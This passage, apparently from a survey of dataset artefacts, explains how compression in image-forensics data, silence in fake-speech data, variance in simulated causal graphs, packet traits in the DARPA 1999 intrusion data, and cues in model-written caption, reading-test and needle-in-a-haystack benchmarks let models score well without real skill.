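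Image size was a second artefact. Each generator in GenImage produces square pictures of one fixed size, whereas the photographs vary in size and are often around 450 pixels a side. ResNet-50 receives every image at 224 by 224 pixels, so a typical photograph shrinks more than a 256-pixel generated picture, and shrinking leaves traces. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors made more mistakes on real photographs close in size to the generated pictures they were trained on. The detector for BigGAN, whose pictures are 128 pixels a side, mostly failed on very small photographs. The effect was visible only after they retrained the detectors on equally compressed images, because the compression artefact otherwise made the classification of real photographs nearly perfect at every size.

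Grommelt and colleagues then built training sets in which real and generated images had the same compression and nearly the same size. This reduced the number of training images from about 320,000 to 75,000, but average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a newer network. If anything, the comparison favours the detectors trained on the original data, because the generated test images were compressed only for the retrained detectors, which removed a cue the original ones could still use.

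The average hides the fact that detectors trained on Stable Diffusion pictures became about 7 percentage points worse at recognising pictures from Wukong, a generator with the same output size. The original benchmark had overstated how well detectors generalised between those generators and understated how well they could generalise to the others.

The effect of compression is harder to explain. All eight parts of GenImage share the difference in compression, so relying on it should have helped a detector on every generator, but removing it from training slightly improved results on other generators. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that the retrained detectors had to learn more general traces. Alternatively, generators trained on JPEG images may imitate JPEG marks, and the old detectors may have learned to tell real marks from one generator's imitations. Grommelt and colleagues did not test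 either explanation.

Later work has adopted corrected data. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a version of GenImage in which the generated images have a JPEG quality close to that of the real ones. This version has only 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, a small fraction of the original. The paper also uses a dataset that stores both real and generated images without compression, and others whose fakes were generated from automatic descriptions of real photographs, so that real and generated images show similar content. Grommelt and colleagues had listed content as a remaining problem because Stable Diffusion was trained on a different collection of photographs from GenImage's real images, and a detector might learn the difference in style. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) confirms that the difference in compression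 can significantly alter results, and therefore reports separate scores for datasets with compressed and uncompressed real images.

### Silence in fake-speech detection

Speech datasets have a similar problem with silence. In the ASVspoof challenges, systems have to tell genuine recordings of speech from synthetic or converted ones. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the genuine recordings in the 2019 data tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end. Speech synthesisers usually produce no such silences, partly because their developers trim silence from the training recordings.

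Müller and colleagues trained a small network to detect fake speech using only the length of each recording's opening silence in seconds. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a system rejects genuine recordings as often as it accepts fake ones, and guessing gives 50%. The network achieved 15.1%. On the two sets of fake speech from the 2021 challenge, its equal error rates were 19.9% and 17.4%, so the newer data had the same fault.

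The artefact was stronger with some synthesis methods than with others. The one-number network had an error rate of 31.1% on the 2019 development set, twice its rate on the test set, because the test set contained more methods that produced little silence. A team that checked only the development set would have underestimated the problem.

The error rate of the one-number network shows that the artefact exists, but not that serious detectors use it. To test whether they do, Müller and colleagues removed the opening and closing silences and retrained RawNet2, an official baseline system for the 2021 challenge.

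| Test data | Error rate with silence | Error rate after training on trimmed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 test set | 3.6% | 15.5% |
| 2021 deepfake set | 6.3% | 20.8% |
| 2021 logical access set | 10.4% | 27.4% |

Three other networks also did much worse after trimming, and they did worse when they received only a random 2.4-second slice of each recording, which often excluded the silences. When Müller and colleagues trimmed only the test recordings, the error rate of one network rose from 7.4% to 35.3%.

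These increases probably overstate the role of duration. A recorded silence contains background noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser may not reproduce well. Müller and colleagues point out that a detector can legitimately use that noise, and that trimming removes it along with the artefact. When the network was tested only on trimmed recordings, it also faced a kind of recording it had never encountered. The experiments show that the detectors depended heavily on the silences, but not how much they depended on the length of those silences. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend giving genuine and fake recordings similar silences rather than removing silence from the data.

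### Variance in simulated causal data

Causal discovery means working out from data which variables cause which. The true answer is rarely known for real systems, so researchers usually test their methods on simulated data. They draw a random network of arrows without loops, called a directed acyclic graph (DAG), and give each arrow a random weight. They then compute each variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that the variances of variables simulated this way tend to reflect the causal order.

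Take a chain in which X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes X₃, with a weight of 1.5 on both arrows:

X₁ = N₁

X₂ = 1.5 X₁ + N₂

X₃ = 1.5 X₂ + N₃

The noise terms N₁, N₂ and N₃ are independent and have a variance of 1. Multiplying a variable by 1.5 multiplies its variance by 1.5², and the variances of independent terms add up, so

Var(X₁) = 1

Var(X₂) = 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25

Var(X₃) = 1.5² × 3.25 + 1 ≈ 8.31.

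Sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order without any causal reasoning. The weights don't have to exceed 1 for this to work. With weights of 0.5, the variances are 1, 1.25 and about 1.31, which is still the right order. In general, if A is the only cause of B and the arrow has weight w, the variance rises from A to B whenever

(1 − w²) Var(A) < Var(N_B).

A weight above 1 always satisfies this condition, and a smaller weight does so if the effect has enough noise of its own.

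Reisach and colleagues measure the pattern with what they call varsortability, the share of directed paths in the graph that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance recovers the causal order, and 0.5 is the chance level. Variance rises along all three paths in the chain (from X₁ to X₂, from X₂ to X₃, and from X₁ to X₃), so its varsortability is 1.

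Varsortability depends on the units. If we recorded X₁ in units one tenth as large, its values would be ten times as large and its variance would be 100. Only the path from X₂ to X₃ would then go from a lower to a higher variance, and varsortability would fall to 1/3, although the causes would be the same. Real measurements have no natural common scale, since nobody can say which units are "right" for a distance or a price.

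In common simulations, the weights have a random size between 0.5 and 2, so two thirds of them exceed 1. Reisach and colleagues found an average varsortability above 0.94 in such simulations. In simulations with nonlinear effects, the averages were lower but still above 0.7.

### A simple baseline and the effect of standardising

Reisach and colleagues wrote a baseline called sortnregress to test how well a method could do using variance alone. It sorts the variables by variance, predicts each one from those before it with a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and draws an arrow to that variable from each remaining predictor. On simulated graphs with 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two methods that had achieved surprisingly good results on such benchmarks.

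NOTEARS searches for the graph with the smallest total squared error. This favours the true direction, as the first two variables of the chain show. If the arrow points from X₁ to X₂, X₁ is unexplained and contributes its variance of 1, and predicting X₂ leaves an error of 1, for a total of 2. If the arrow is reversed, X₂ contributes its variance of 3.25 and predicting X₁ leaves an error of about 0.31, for a total of 3.56. The true direction gives the smaller total because it explains the variable with the larger variance.

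Standardising the data (rescaling every variable to a variance of 1) removes this advantage. Both directions in the example then have a total error of about 1.31. When Reisach and colleagues standardised the simulated data, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise did far worse, and sortnregress did no better than with a random order. A second version of GOLEM, which allows unequal noise, improved but still failed to recover the true graph. In 2021, Kaiser and Sipos independently reported the drop in NOTEARS's performance.

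Part of a drop like this could be unavoidable, because several graphs can fit the same data equally well and no method can choose between them without further assumptions. Reisach and colleagues therefore also checked whether the methods found the right group of equally good graphs, and on standardised data the methods failed this test too. The artefact does not affect methods that don't depend on the scale of the data, such as the older PC algorithm, which tests whether variables are independent.

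Whether high varsortability is an artefact depends on how common it is in real data. Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of 0.57, close to chance, on a real 11-variable dataset of protein signals in cells. No method did consistently well on that dataset, and most did about as well as random ordering or a graph without any arrows. This is only one dataset, and Reisach and colleagues accept that when variances carry causal information, a method should use them. But a benchmark whose varsortability averages above 0.94 gives such a method an advantage it may not have on real data.

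### What standardising leaves behind

Standardising equalises the variances but leaves the correlations as they were, and the correlations also contain a trace of the simulation. If a variable X has a single cause, the squared correlation between them is

1 − Var(N) / Var(X),

where N is the noise in X and both variances are those before standardising. As the variance grows along a chain, noise makes up a smaller share of it, and each variable correlates more strongly with its cause. In the chain with weights of 1.5, the correlation is about 0.83 between X₁ and X₂ and about 0.94 between X₂ and X₃.

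Reisach and colleagues used this to decide which way a chain runs, choosing the direction in which the correlations tend to increase. They applied this rule to standardised data from chains of different lengths, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Variables in the chain | Weights between 0.5 and 2 | Weights between 0.5 and 0.9 | Weights between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.0% | 62.4% | 55.9% |
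| 5 | 86.6% | 68.7% | 57.3% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 70.7% | 56.1% |

With strong weights and ten variables, the rule is almost always right. But if the noise follows a normal distribution, a chain and its reverse can produce exactly the same correlations, so the direction can't be determined from the data alone. The rule relies on the builder's choice to draw all the weights independently from one range and all the noise levels from another, which makes rising correlations more common than falling ones. Smaller weights weaken the trace considerably but don't eliminate it.

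Another remedy, which Mooij and colleagues proposed in 2020, is to shrink the weights during the simulation so that the variables have roughly similar scales. It reduced the original artefact less than standardising did. Sorting by variance still found the direction of 85% of three-variable chains with strong weights, compared with 98% before the adjustment.

### Simulated network attacks

Intrusion detection systems monitor network traffic for attacks. Some of them, called anomaly detectors, learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it. Testing them on real traffic is difficult because it contains private emails and passwords, which organisations can't publish. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory therefore simulated both the ordinary traffic of a small government site and the attacks on it, with funding from DARPA, the American defence research agency. Lippmann,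 Haines and colleagues report the results in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*. They launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types against computers in the simulated network, and eight research groups tested their systems on the recordings.

The simulation's developers took the mix of protocols and the hourly traffic rates from a real Air Force base, injected errors on purpose and composed emails from realistic word pairs. Still, many attacks could be distinguished from the background traffic because their "time to live" (TTL) was lower by one. TTL is a counter in the header, the delivery information at the start of each packet of internet data. The sender sets it and each router on the way lowers it by one, so that lost packets eventually expire.

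In *PHAD* (2001), Mahoney and Chan presented an anomaly detector that monitored 33 header fields and found 72 of 201 attacks, with 10 false alarms a day. They later realised that many of these detections depended on the TTL field. In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (2003), they attribute the difference in TTL values between attacks and background traffic to the simulation, which produced the two on different physical machines even when the packets had the same sender address. The TTL therefore indicated which machine had sent a packet, which happened to coincide with whether the packet was hostile.

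To test how easily such marks could reveal attacks, Mahoney and Chan wrote a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It examines one byte in the header of each packet that opens a connection to the network. During training it records which of the 256 possible values occur, and during testing it raises an alarm at any other value. They used the first two weeks of data to choose promising bytes, then tested them on the remaining weeks, which contained 177 usable attacks. They repeated the test with a similar amount of real traffic from a university server mixed in, to see how the detector would perform on a real network.

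| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks found / false alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Sender's address, fourth byte | 71 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| TTL | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Packet size, low byte | 15 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

The best version of the single-byte detector found 45% of the attacks, while the top four systems in the official evaluation found between 40% and 55%. The comparison is rough because the official scores counted only the attacks each system was designed to detect. Even so, a detector that reads one byte should not come close to systems that combined several kinds of evidence.

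The sender's address was an even better cue than the TTL, but for a different reason. Mahoney and Chan found the simulated background traffic far too regular compared with their university's traffic.

| Property | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Different TTL values | 9 | 177 |
| Different outside addresses opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Different TCP window sizes | 7 | 523 |
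| Different programs requesting web pages | 5 | 807 |

The training data contained only 29 outside addresses, so almost any new address looked suspicious. The one-byte detector flagged attacks on public web and mail servers only because the attacker's address was new, although real public servers constantly receive visitors from new addresses. This artefact came from background traffic that was too clean, whereas the TTL artefact was in the attack packets themselves.

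Some of the differences in the table have causes other than simulation. The university traffic dates from 2001 and 2002, comes from a single server behind a firewall and includes newer web software. But age and location are unlikely to explain why the number of outside addresses differs by a factor of more than 800, or why almost half of the real addresses appeared in only one connection while none of the simulated ones did.

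Mixing in real traffic made most of the questionable detections disappear. In the mixed data, only one attack was still detectable from the sender's address. That attack forges addresses from an unassigned range, which is a plausible reason for an alarm. The attack packets kept their unusual TTL values, but these were no longer new because real traffic contains many different TTL values. A classifier trained on labelled attacks, rather than only on normal traffic, might still be able to use them.

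In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) noted that researchers had used the 1999 DARPA data widely even though its artefacts were known. Using NetADHICT, a tool for analysing network traffic, they easily detected several of these artefacts, including the lack of damaged packets, and also found extreme variation in the traffic over time.

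## Test items written by rules and by language models

Edits to text also leave traces, and the best-documented ones are in benchmarks for compositionality, the ability to understand how the parts of a scene fit together. For example, a vision-language model is given a photograph of a girl in white facing a man in black, and must choose between a true caption and one in which the colours are swapped. A person usually wrote the true caption, and the benchmark's builder changed a few of its words to make the false one, called a hard negative. Until 2023, most builders used a simple program to make these changes.

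### How a rule makes a false caption

Given the caption "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches", the program sorts the words into objects (man, racket), attributes (colours, sizes) and relations (swinging), then makes one of four edits.

| Edit | What the program does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchanges two words of the same type | Group swinging tennis racket while man of people watches |
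| Replace | Puts in another word of the same type | Man swinging tennis soup while group of people watches |
| Negate | Adds "no" or "not" | Man swinging not tennis racket while group of people watches |
| Shuffle | Reorders the words | Racket people man watches tennis of while swinging group |

The swap breaks up "group of people" because the rule moves single words. The replacement is grammatical but makes no sense, because the program treats soup like any other object. Anyone could reject these captions without seeing the photograph. A careful writer would have moved the whole phrase, giving "Group of people swinging tennis racket while man watches". That sentence could describe a different photograph, so a model needs the photograph to reject it.

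Published benchmarks contain many false captions that are implausible or ungrammatical. ARO has "The grass is eating the horse", VL-CheckList has "Empty zebras", and CREPE has "Right has word another word". The true captions describe real photographs, so they are nearly always plausible. Plausibility and good grammar therefore predict the right answer in these benchmarks, although they would help little in choosing between two sensible descriptions of a scene.

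### Choosing a caption without the photograph

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, measured how far a model could get on these cues alone. They used two text-only models: Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and a model that rates grammar. Each one picked the caption to which it gave the higher score. Hsieh and colleagues compared them with 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a text matches an image. Vera beat every version of CLIP on nine of the ten tasks. (Chance differs between tasks because some offer more than two captions.)

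| Task | Vera, without the image | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|
| CREPE, replaced words | 43.7% | 27.6% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8% | 32.7% |
| CREPE, negation | 66.2% | 31.3% |
| ARO, relations | 61.7% | 53.9% |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| ARO, word order (COCO captions) | 59.8% | 44.9% |
| ARO, word order (Flickr captions) | 63.5% | 52.5% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5% | 87.9% |
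| VL-CheckList, attributes | 74.0% | 70.4% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7% | 77.0% |

The grammar model did even better on the two word-order tasks, scoring about 75%, but it beat the CLIP models on only four tasks overall. Nonsense was therefore a cue on more tasks than bad grammar was.

The table shows that the benchmarks contain an artefact. It also suggests that the CLIP models made little use of it, since a model that relied on it would have scored much closer to Vera.

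### Generating and filtering better captions

Hsieh and colleagues then built SugarCrepe, a benchmark of 7,512 items based on photographs and captions from the COCO collection. Each item has one true and one false caption.

ChatGPT wrote the false captions. To replace a word, it listed the objects in the true caption, proposed a substitute for one of them, and wrote the new sentence. The prompt specified fluent, sensible captions and included several worked examples. For a swap, ChatGPT first had to determine whether any two phrases could change places and still make sense. Hsieh and colleagues dropped shuffling, which almost never produces a sensible sentence, and negation, because the word "not" identifies the false caption. They introduced an edit that adds an object or attribute, such as a squirrel beside the elephant in the original caption.

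People then checked the false captions against the photographs, because some edits leave a caption true. For example, if "a man and a child sitting on a sofa" becomes "a man and a girl sitting on a sofa", both captions may fit.

The last step was a filter. For each item, Hsieh and colleagues calculated two gaps,

g₁ = M₁(true caption) − M₁(false caption)

g₂ = M₂(true caption) − M₂(false caption),

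where M₁ and M₂ are the scores from the plausibility and grammar models. Both gaps lie between −1 and 1, so each item is a point in a square. They divided the square into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and matched each cell with the one directly opposite it across the centre. Whenever one cell of a pair held more items, they discarded items from it at random until the two were equal. Suppose 40 items have a plausibility gap near 0.3 and a grammar gap near 0.1, and 15 items have gaps near −0.3 and −0.1. The filter keeps all of the 15 and a random 15 of the 40. Among the 30 that remain, the true caption has the higher score exactly half the time.

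After filtering, Vera and the grammar model scored between 49% and 50% on every type of item. The filter guarantees that result, so the scores don't show whether the items contain other cues. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their two cues may not be the only ones a model could exploit.

### Which scores had been too high

Some researchers had tried to improve CLIP by training it to reject rule-made hard negatives, an approach known as NegCLIP, and had achieved excellent results on the older benchmarks. To test how much of this improvement was real, Hsieh and colleagues recreated the older rules on COCO captions, so that both tests had the same kind of true caption and two options per item. The table compares CLIP after ordinary further training on COCO with CLIP after training that included hard negatives of the type named in the first column.

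| Edit used in training | Rule-made test: without → with hard negatives | SugarCrepe: without → with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 77.1% → 94.5% | 84.8% → 88.3% |
| Swap | 68.8% → 94.5% | 70.8% → 76.2% |
| Negate (compared with "add" in SugarCrepe) | 61.2% → 99.5% | 85.6% → 85.8% |

The last row isn't an exact comparison, because adding an object differs from adding "not". SugarCrepe also leaves less room for improvement on replacements, because the starting score is higher. But training on hard negatives removed about three quarters of the errors on rule-made replacements and less than a quarter on SugarCrepe's, so most of the apparent progress came from learning what rule-made captions look like.

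CLIP models without this training show no such pattern. One standard version scored higher on SugarCrepe's replacements than on the rule-made ones (80.8% against 75.7%) and lower on its swaps (63.3% against 71.6%). The artefact mainly inflated the scores of models that had learned to use it in training.

### Captions that changed and stayed true

SugarCrepe's false captions are more sensible than those in older benchmarks, but every edited caption is still false, so a model could do well by detecting edits without understanding them. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) distinguished these two abilities by using hard positives, which are captions that remain true after a small edit. They added one to each of 56,191 existing items, for a total of 112,382 hard negatives and hard positives.

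About half the items came from VL-CheckList, whose builders had made false captions by replacing a word in true ones. Kamath and colleagues wrote fixed synonyms by hand for 14 common relations and 24 common attributes. For example, VL-CheckList paired the true caption "cutting board next to pan" with the false caption "cutting board far from pan", and they added "cutting board near pan". The other items came from ARO, which turns "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open cat and the crouched door". The hard positive for this caption is "the open door and the crouched cat", which changes the order but keeps each adjective with its noun.

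In the ordinary test, a model only has to score the original caption higher than the false one. In the stricter test, it must score both the original and the hard positive higher than the false caption. Kamath and colleagues also counted how often a model was inconsistent, placing one true caption above the false one and the other below it. The results for replaced words were as follows.

| Model | Ordinary test | Stricter test | Inconsistent |
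|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 21.5% |
| SVLC (trained on hard negatives) | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| DAC-LLM (trained on hard negatives and model-written captions) | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 0% |

Kamath and colleagues emphasise the drop in scores between the two tests, which reaches 38.7 points for DAC-LLM. But the score expected from guessing also drops, by 16.7 points, because only two of the six possible orders of three captions put the false one last. CLIP's own drop of 14.9 points is therefore weak evidence of a problem. Comparing each trained model with CLIP is more revealing. DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP shrinks from 26 points in the ordinary test to 2 points in the stricter one.

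The trained models do much better in the same comparison on swapped words. DAC-LLM leads CLIP by 11.5 points in both tests, and NegCLIP's lead shrinks only from 10.4 points to 7.1. Kamath and colleagues report that training on hard negatives made models more inconsistent in almost all cases, but their figures show inconsistency rising in only 10 of 14. Their criticism is convincing for replaced words and for the models with the largest gains there.

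Kamath and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data. Every edited caption in it was wrong, so a model could minimise its errors by giving a low score to anything that looked edited. DAC-LLM's average match scores fit this explanation. They were 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for false ones and 0.131 for hard positives, which were edited but still correct. The hard positives separated the cue from the right answer, as Pfungst's tests did with Clever Hans, and the model's scores tracked the cue. Some of the synonyms are odd, however. "Brown grass" became "chestnut grass", for instance, and a model might give that caption a low score because hardly anyone describes grass that way.

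Kamath and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 to write a hard positive for each of 591,753 COCO captions, then trained CLIP on these together with hard negatives. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, this slightly raised the score on replaced words in the stricter test, from 55.7% to 58.0%, but lowered it in the ordinary test, from 73.9% to 69.0%.

### Length and style in model-written captions

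Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, found that SugarCrepe itself has strong cues that its filter missed. They examined 17 compositionality benchmarks and tried several text-only methods. One was to ask how probable each caption is according to the language model LLaMA-2, which splits text into tokens (words or parts of words). The log-probability of a caption C is

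log P(C) = Σ log P(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁),

where cᵢ is the i-th token. Every term is negative, so a longer caption usually has a lower total. An example in SugarCrepe's own prompt turns "An elephant standing under the shade of a tree" into "An elephant and a squirrel standing under the shade of a tree". If every word were one token and contributed −3, the totals would be −27 and −36, and the true caption would win because it is shorter. Dividing the total by the number of tokens removes this direct effect of length.

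Udandarao and colleagues also trained an image-captioning model and then gave it only the captions. The table includes a version trained further on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's true captions. A standard small version of CLIP is the only one of the four that receives the image.

| SugarCrepe items | CLIP | LLaMA-2, total | LLaMA-2, per token | Captioning model, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
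| Add attribute | 68.2% | 93.6% | 51.6% | 99.3% |
| Add object | 77.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% | 97.8% |
| Replace attribute | 80.0% | 59.0% | 55.3% | 74.0% |
| Replace relation | 69.2% | 67.4% | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Replace object | 90.9% | 46.3% | 43.2% | 71.6% |
| Swap attribute | 64.0% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 78.4% |
| Swap object | 61.4% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 74.4% |
| Average | 72.9% | 70.9% | 52.5% | 82.4% |

Length is the obvious cue in the items with an addition, which make up 37% of SugarCrepe. The edit itself makes the false caption longer, so making the captions equally plausible could not have removed this cue. For added objects, choosing the caption with the higher probability per token is right only 16.3% of the time. A score this far below chance is as much a sign of an artefact as one above chance, because choosing the caption with the lower probability would be right about 84% of the time.

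Length is only part of the explanation. Without the two "add" rows, the captioning model averages 76.0%, compared with 73.1% for CLIP. Further training on COCO raised the captioning model's overall average from 79.0% to 82.4%, which suggests that part of the remaining cue is the style of COCO's human-written captions. ChatGPT's edits depart from that style even when the sentence is sensible.

A model that sees no image matches even the best of the 17 CLIP models that Hsieh and colleagues tested, which averages about 82% on the same items. The benchmark's problem is therefore not limited to the comparison with one small CLIP model. CLIP has a clear lead only on replaced objects and, by a smaller margin, on replaced attributes.

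Udandarao and colleagues also showed why the filter failed. Filtering against one model balances that model's scores but leaves whatever other models can detect. In their test, the grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues had used in the filter averaged 52.7%, while two closely related models trained for other purposes averaged 67.8% and 68.5%. A larger text-only model, Flan-T5-XL, reached 79.5%.

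Hallucination tests such as HaluEval could have the same problem, because a language model writes the false answers while the right ones come from existing datasets. If the false answers tend to be longer or more fully phrased, a system could flag them without checking any facts. The caption studies can't show whether this happens in HaluEval, because its questions, right answers and instructions to the model are all different. It would be useful to measure how well answer length alone separates right from false answers, and then repeat the hallucination test with pairs of equal length.

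### A lighter check in 2026

SugarCrepe's procedure takes a lot of work, and some benchmark builders no longer attempt it. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) present COMPASS, a benchmark with hundreds of thousands of image-caption pairs, and say that people cannot feasibly check and filter that many. GPT-4o mini wrote both the true captions, from structured descriptions of the photographs, and the substitutes used in the false ones. This removes the contrast between human and machine style that Udandarao and colleagues found in SugarCrepe.

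To test for remaining cues, Gandhi and colleagues calculated each caption's perplexity, which is higher when the language model GPT-2 assigns the caption's words lower probability. In the main tests of individual skills, each true caption has four false ones, and they compared it only with the false caption closest to it in perplexity. They measured the difference with an effect size that is 0 when the true and false captions have the same distribution of perplexity and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. It was below 0.1 for changed objects and attributes and about 0.26 for changed relations, which they consider negligible to small.

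They argue that this is a worst case for anyone trying to cheat, because a text-only model must rank the true caption above all four false ones, including the closest. This sets only a loose upper limit on the model's accuracy. Guessing among five captions is right 20% of the time, but a method that beat the closest false caption half the time could be right far more often than 20% if it easily beat the other three.

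The effect size also compares all true captions with all false ones, whereas a model compares captions of the same photograph. Perplexity varies widely between photographs, so if every false caption had a perplexity 2% higher than its true counterpart, the two distributions would overlap almost completely. The effect size would be close to 0, but a text-only model could still pick the right caption every time. Gandhi and colleagues chose their measure over a text-only test because it does not depend on the task format, but the format determines whether a cue is useful.

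### Rebuilding two reading tests with a language model

In the caption benchmarks, a language model edits a sentence that a person wrote. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) studied what happens when a language model also writes the questions. They used two respected reading tests based on Wikipedia passages: CondaQA, which tests whether a model understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP, which tests reasoning with quantities, such as how much more one painting sold for than another.

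Both tests include edited versions of their items, which show whether a model follows the text. Suppose a passage says that a fire destroyed everything a man owned except his guitar and his car, and the question is whether he could play his guitar afterwards. An edit can move the guitar to the list of things destroyed, which changes the answer. A model counts as consistent only if it answers every version of an item correctly.

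Gill and colleagues gave the original passages to GPT-4 Turbo and asked it for new questions and edits. The model produced many invalid items when given the instructions written for human workers, so the researchers developed new prompts over several rounds. In the final procedure, the model wrote eight questions per passage and checked them against the guidelines in separate calls, and the researchers kept the first one that passed. One of the researchers judged samples by hand and found 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid.

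Sixteen language-processing researchers and doctoral students compared the new items with the originals, seeing the human-written and model-written versions in random order. The table shows the share of items they considered valid.

| Item | Model-written | Original |
|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 64.5% | 58.1% |
| CondaQA edits that rephrase the negation | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| CondaQA edits that change what is negated | 64.5% | 61.3% |
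| CondaQA edits that remove the negation | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| DROP questions | 81.2% | 78.1% |
| DROP edits that add a step of reasoning | 78.1% | 84.4% |

Each percentage is based on only 31 or 32 items, so the difference for CondaQA questions is just two questions. The judges also often disagreed with the researcher who had checked the items. The study shows that experts looking at the model's items would have had little reason to reject them, but it can't show that those items are better.

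### Easier questions, uncertain cause

Gill and colleagues then kept only the valid items for which at least two of three people gave the same answer, and tested language models on them. An earlier version of the paper gives the following scores for five models. The DROP score measures how much the words of a model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Model | CondaQA: original → model-written | DROP: original → model-written |
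|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 59.3 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 61.7 → 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 74.3 → 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 57.9 → 75.8 |

Every model did better on the new questions. On CondaQA the ranking also changed, with GPT-4o moving from last place to first. Llama went from the most consistent model across the original bundles, at 51.2%, to the least consistent across the new ones, at 36.4%. There were only 44 new bundles, so each one counts for more than two percentage points, and some of the reordering could be due to chance. On DROP, the ranking of the five models by score did not change.

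The gap of 17 to 24 points on DROP is weak evidence that GPT-4 Turbo's questions are easier than DROP as a whole, because the original questions in this sample were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them and 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 original questions, which is close to its 84.8 on the model-written ones. Gill and colleagues considered whether the sample was harder because it has more questions with numerical answers, which are marked more strictly, but rejected this explanation because the model-written set has an even higher share of such questions.

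GPT-4 Turbo gained less on the CondaQA questions it wrote than three of the other four models did, so the figures don't support the idea that scores were higher because models find their own questions easier. The models may also have seen the original tests in their training data, which would have raised their scores on the original questions and made the gap smaller.

Gill and colleagues suggest that the new questions may contain systematic patterns or lack the creativity of human ones. Only a pattern that points to the answer would be an artefact, since plain questions that demand less reasoning are just easier. The direct evidence suggests that the new questions are plainer. The human questions in CondaQA are considerably longer, and the judges' preferences probably reflect simpler edits that follow the guidelines more closely. Selection may also have made the questions easier, because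 requiring people to agree on the answer tends to remove the hardest items.

These tests do not show that the models exploited a pattern. Gill and colleagues did not run a partial-input baseline, such as giving the models the questions without the passages. Most answers in CondaQA are "yes", "no" or "don't know", so if GPT-4 Turbo's phrasing tended to correlate with one of them, a model could score points without using the passage.

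## Facts and cues inserted into prompts

Some language models can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long novels. Testing whether a model can use a text that long requires a question whose answer is at a known place in it. The simplest way to get one is to write the answer and insert it. Kamradt (2023) did this in *LLMTest_NeedleInAHaystack*, inserting a sentence (the needle) into essays (the haystack) by Paul Graham, an investor who writes mainly about start-ups and programming.

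*LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) describes a needle stating that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" The tester varies the haystack's length and the needle's depth, and scores the model's answer for each combination.

### Why the needle is easy to find

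The most obvious help is that the question repeats the whole first half of the needle, and no other sentence in the essays is likely to match it as closely. The answer also comes immediately after the repeated words, a pattern that *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) calls "forward retrieval". In a variant from *Long Context Transfer from Language to Vision* (2024), the needle gives "the special magic Singapore number" and the prompt ends with the needle's opening words, so the model only has to continue a sentence it has already seen.

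The needle is also unrelated to the text around it: the essays are about founding companies, and the needle is about sandwiches in a park. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduces a benchmark of questions about whole novels, argues that such needles are easier to retrieve.

Some needles also have a distinctive format. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid a "secret passphrase" of five random letters and digits in old books. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses a random identifier as the "magic word". The sandwich sentence has been public since 2023, so it may be in newer models' training data. A random code created for the test avoids this leakage, but it also makes the target more conspicuous because it looks like nothing else in the haystack.

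Adding more needles of the same kind can weaken the format cue. *Long Context Transfer from Language to Vision* includes a harder version with three or five extra "magic numbers" for other cities. A model can no longer succeed by finding the only magic number, but it can still find the right one by matching the word "Singapore" in the question.

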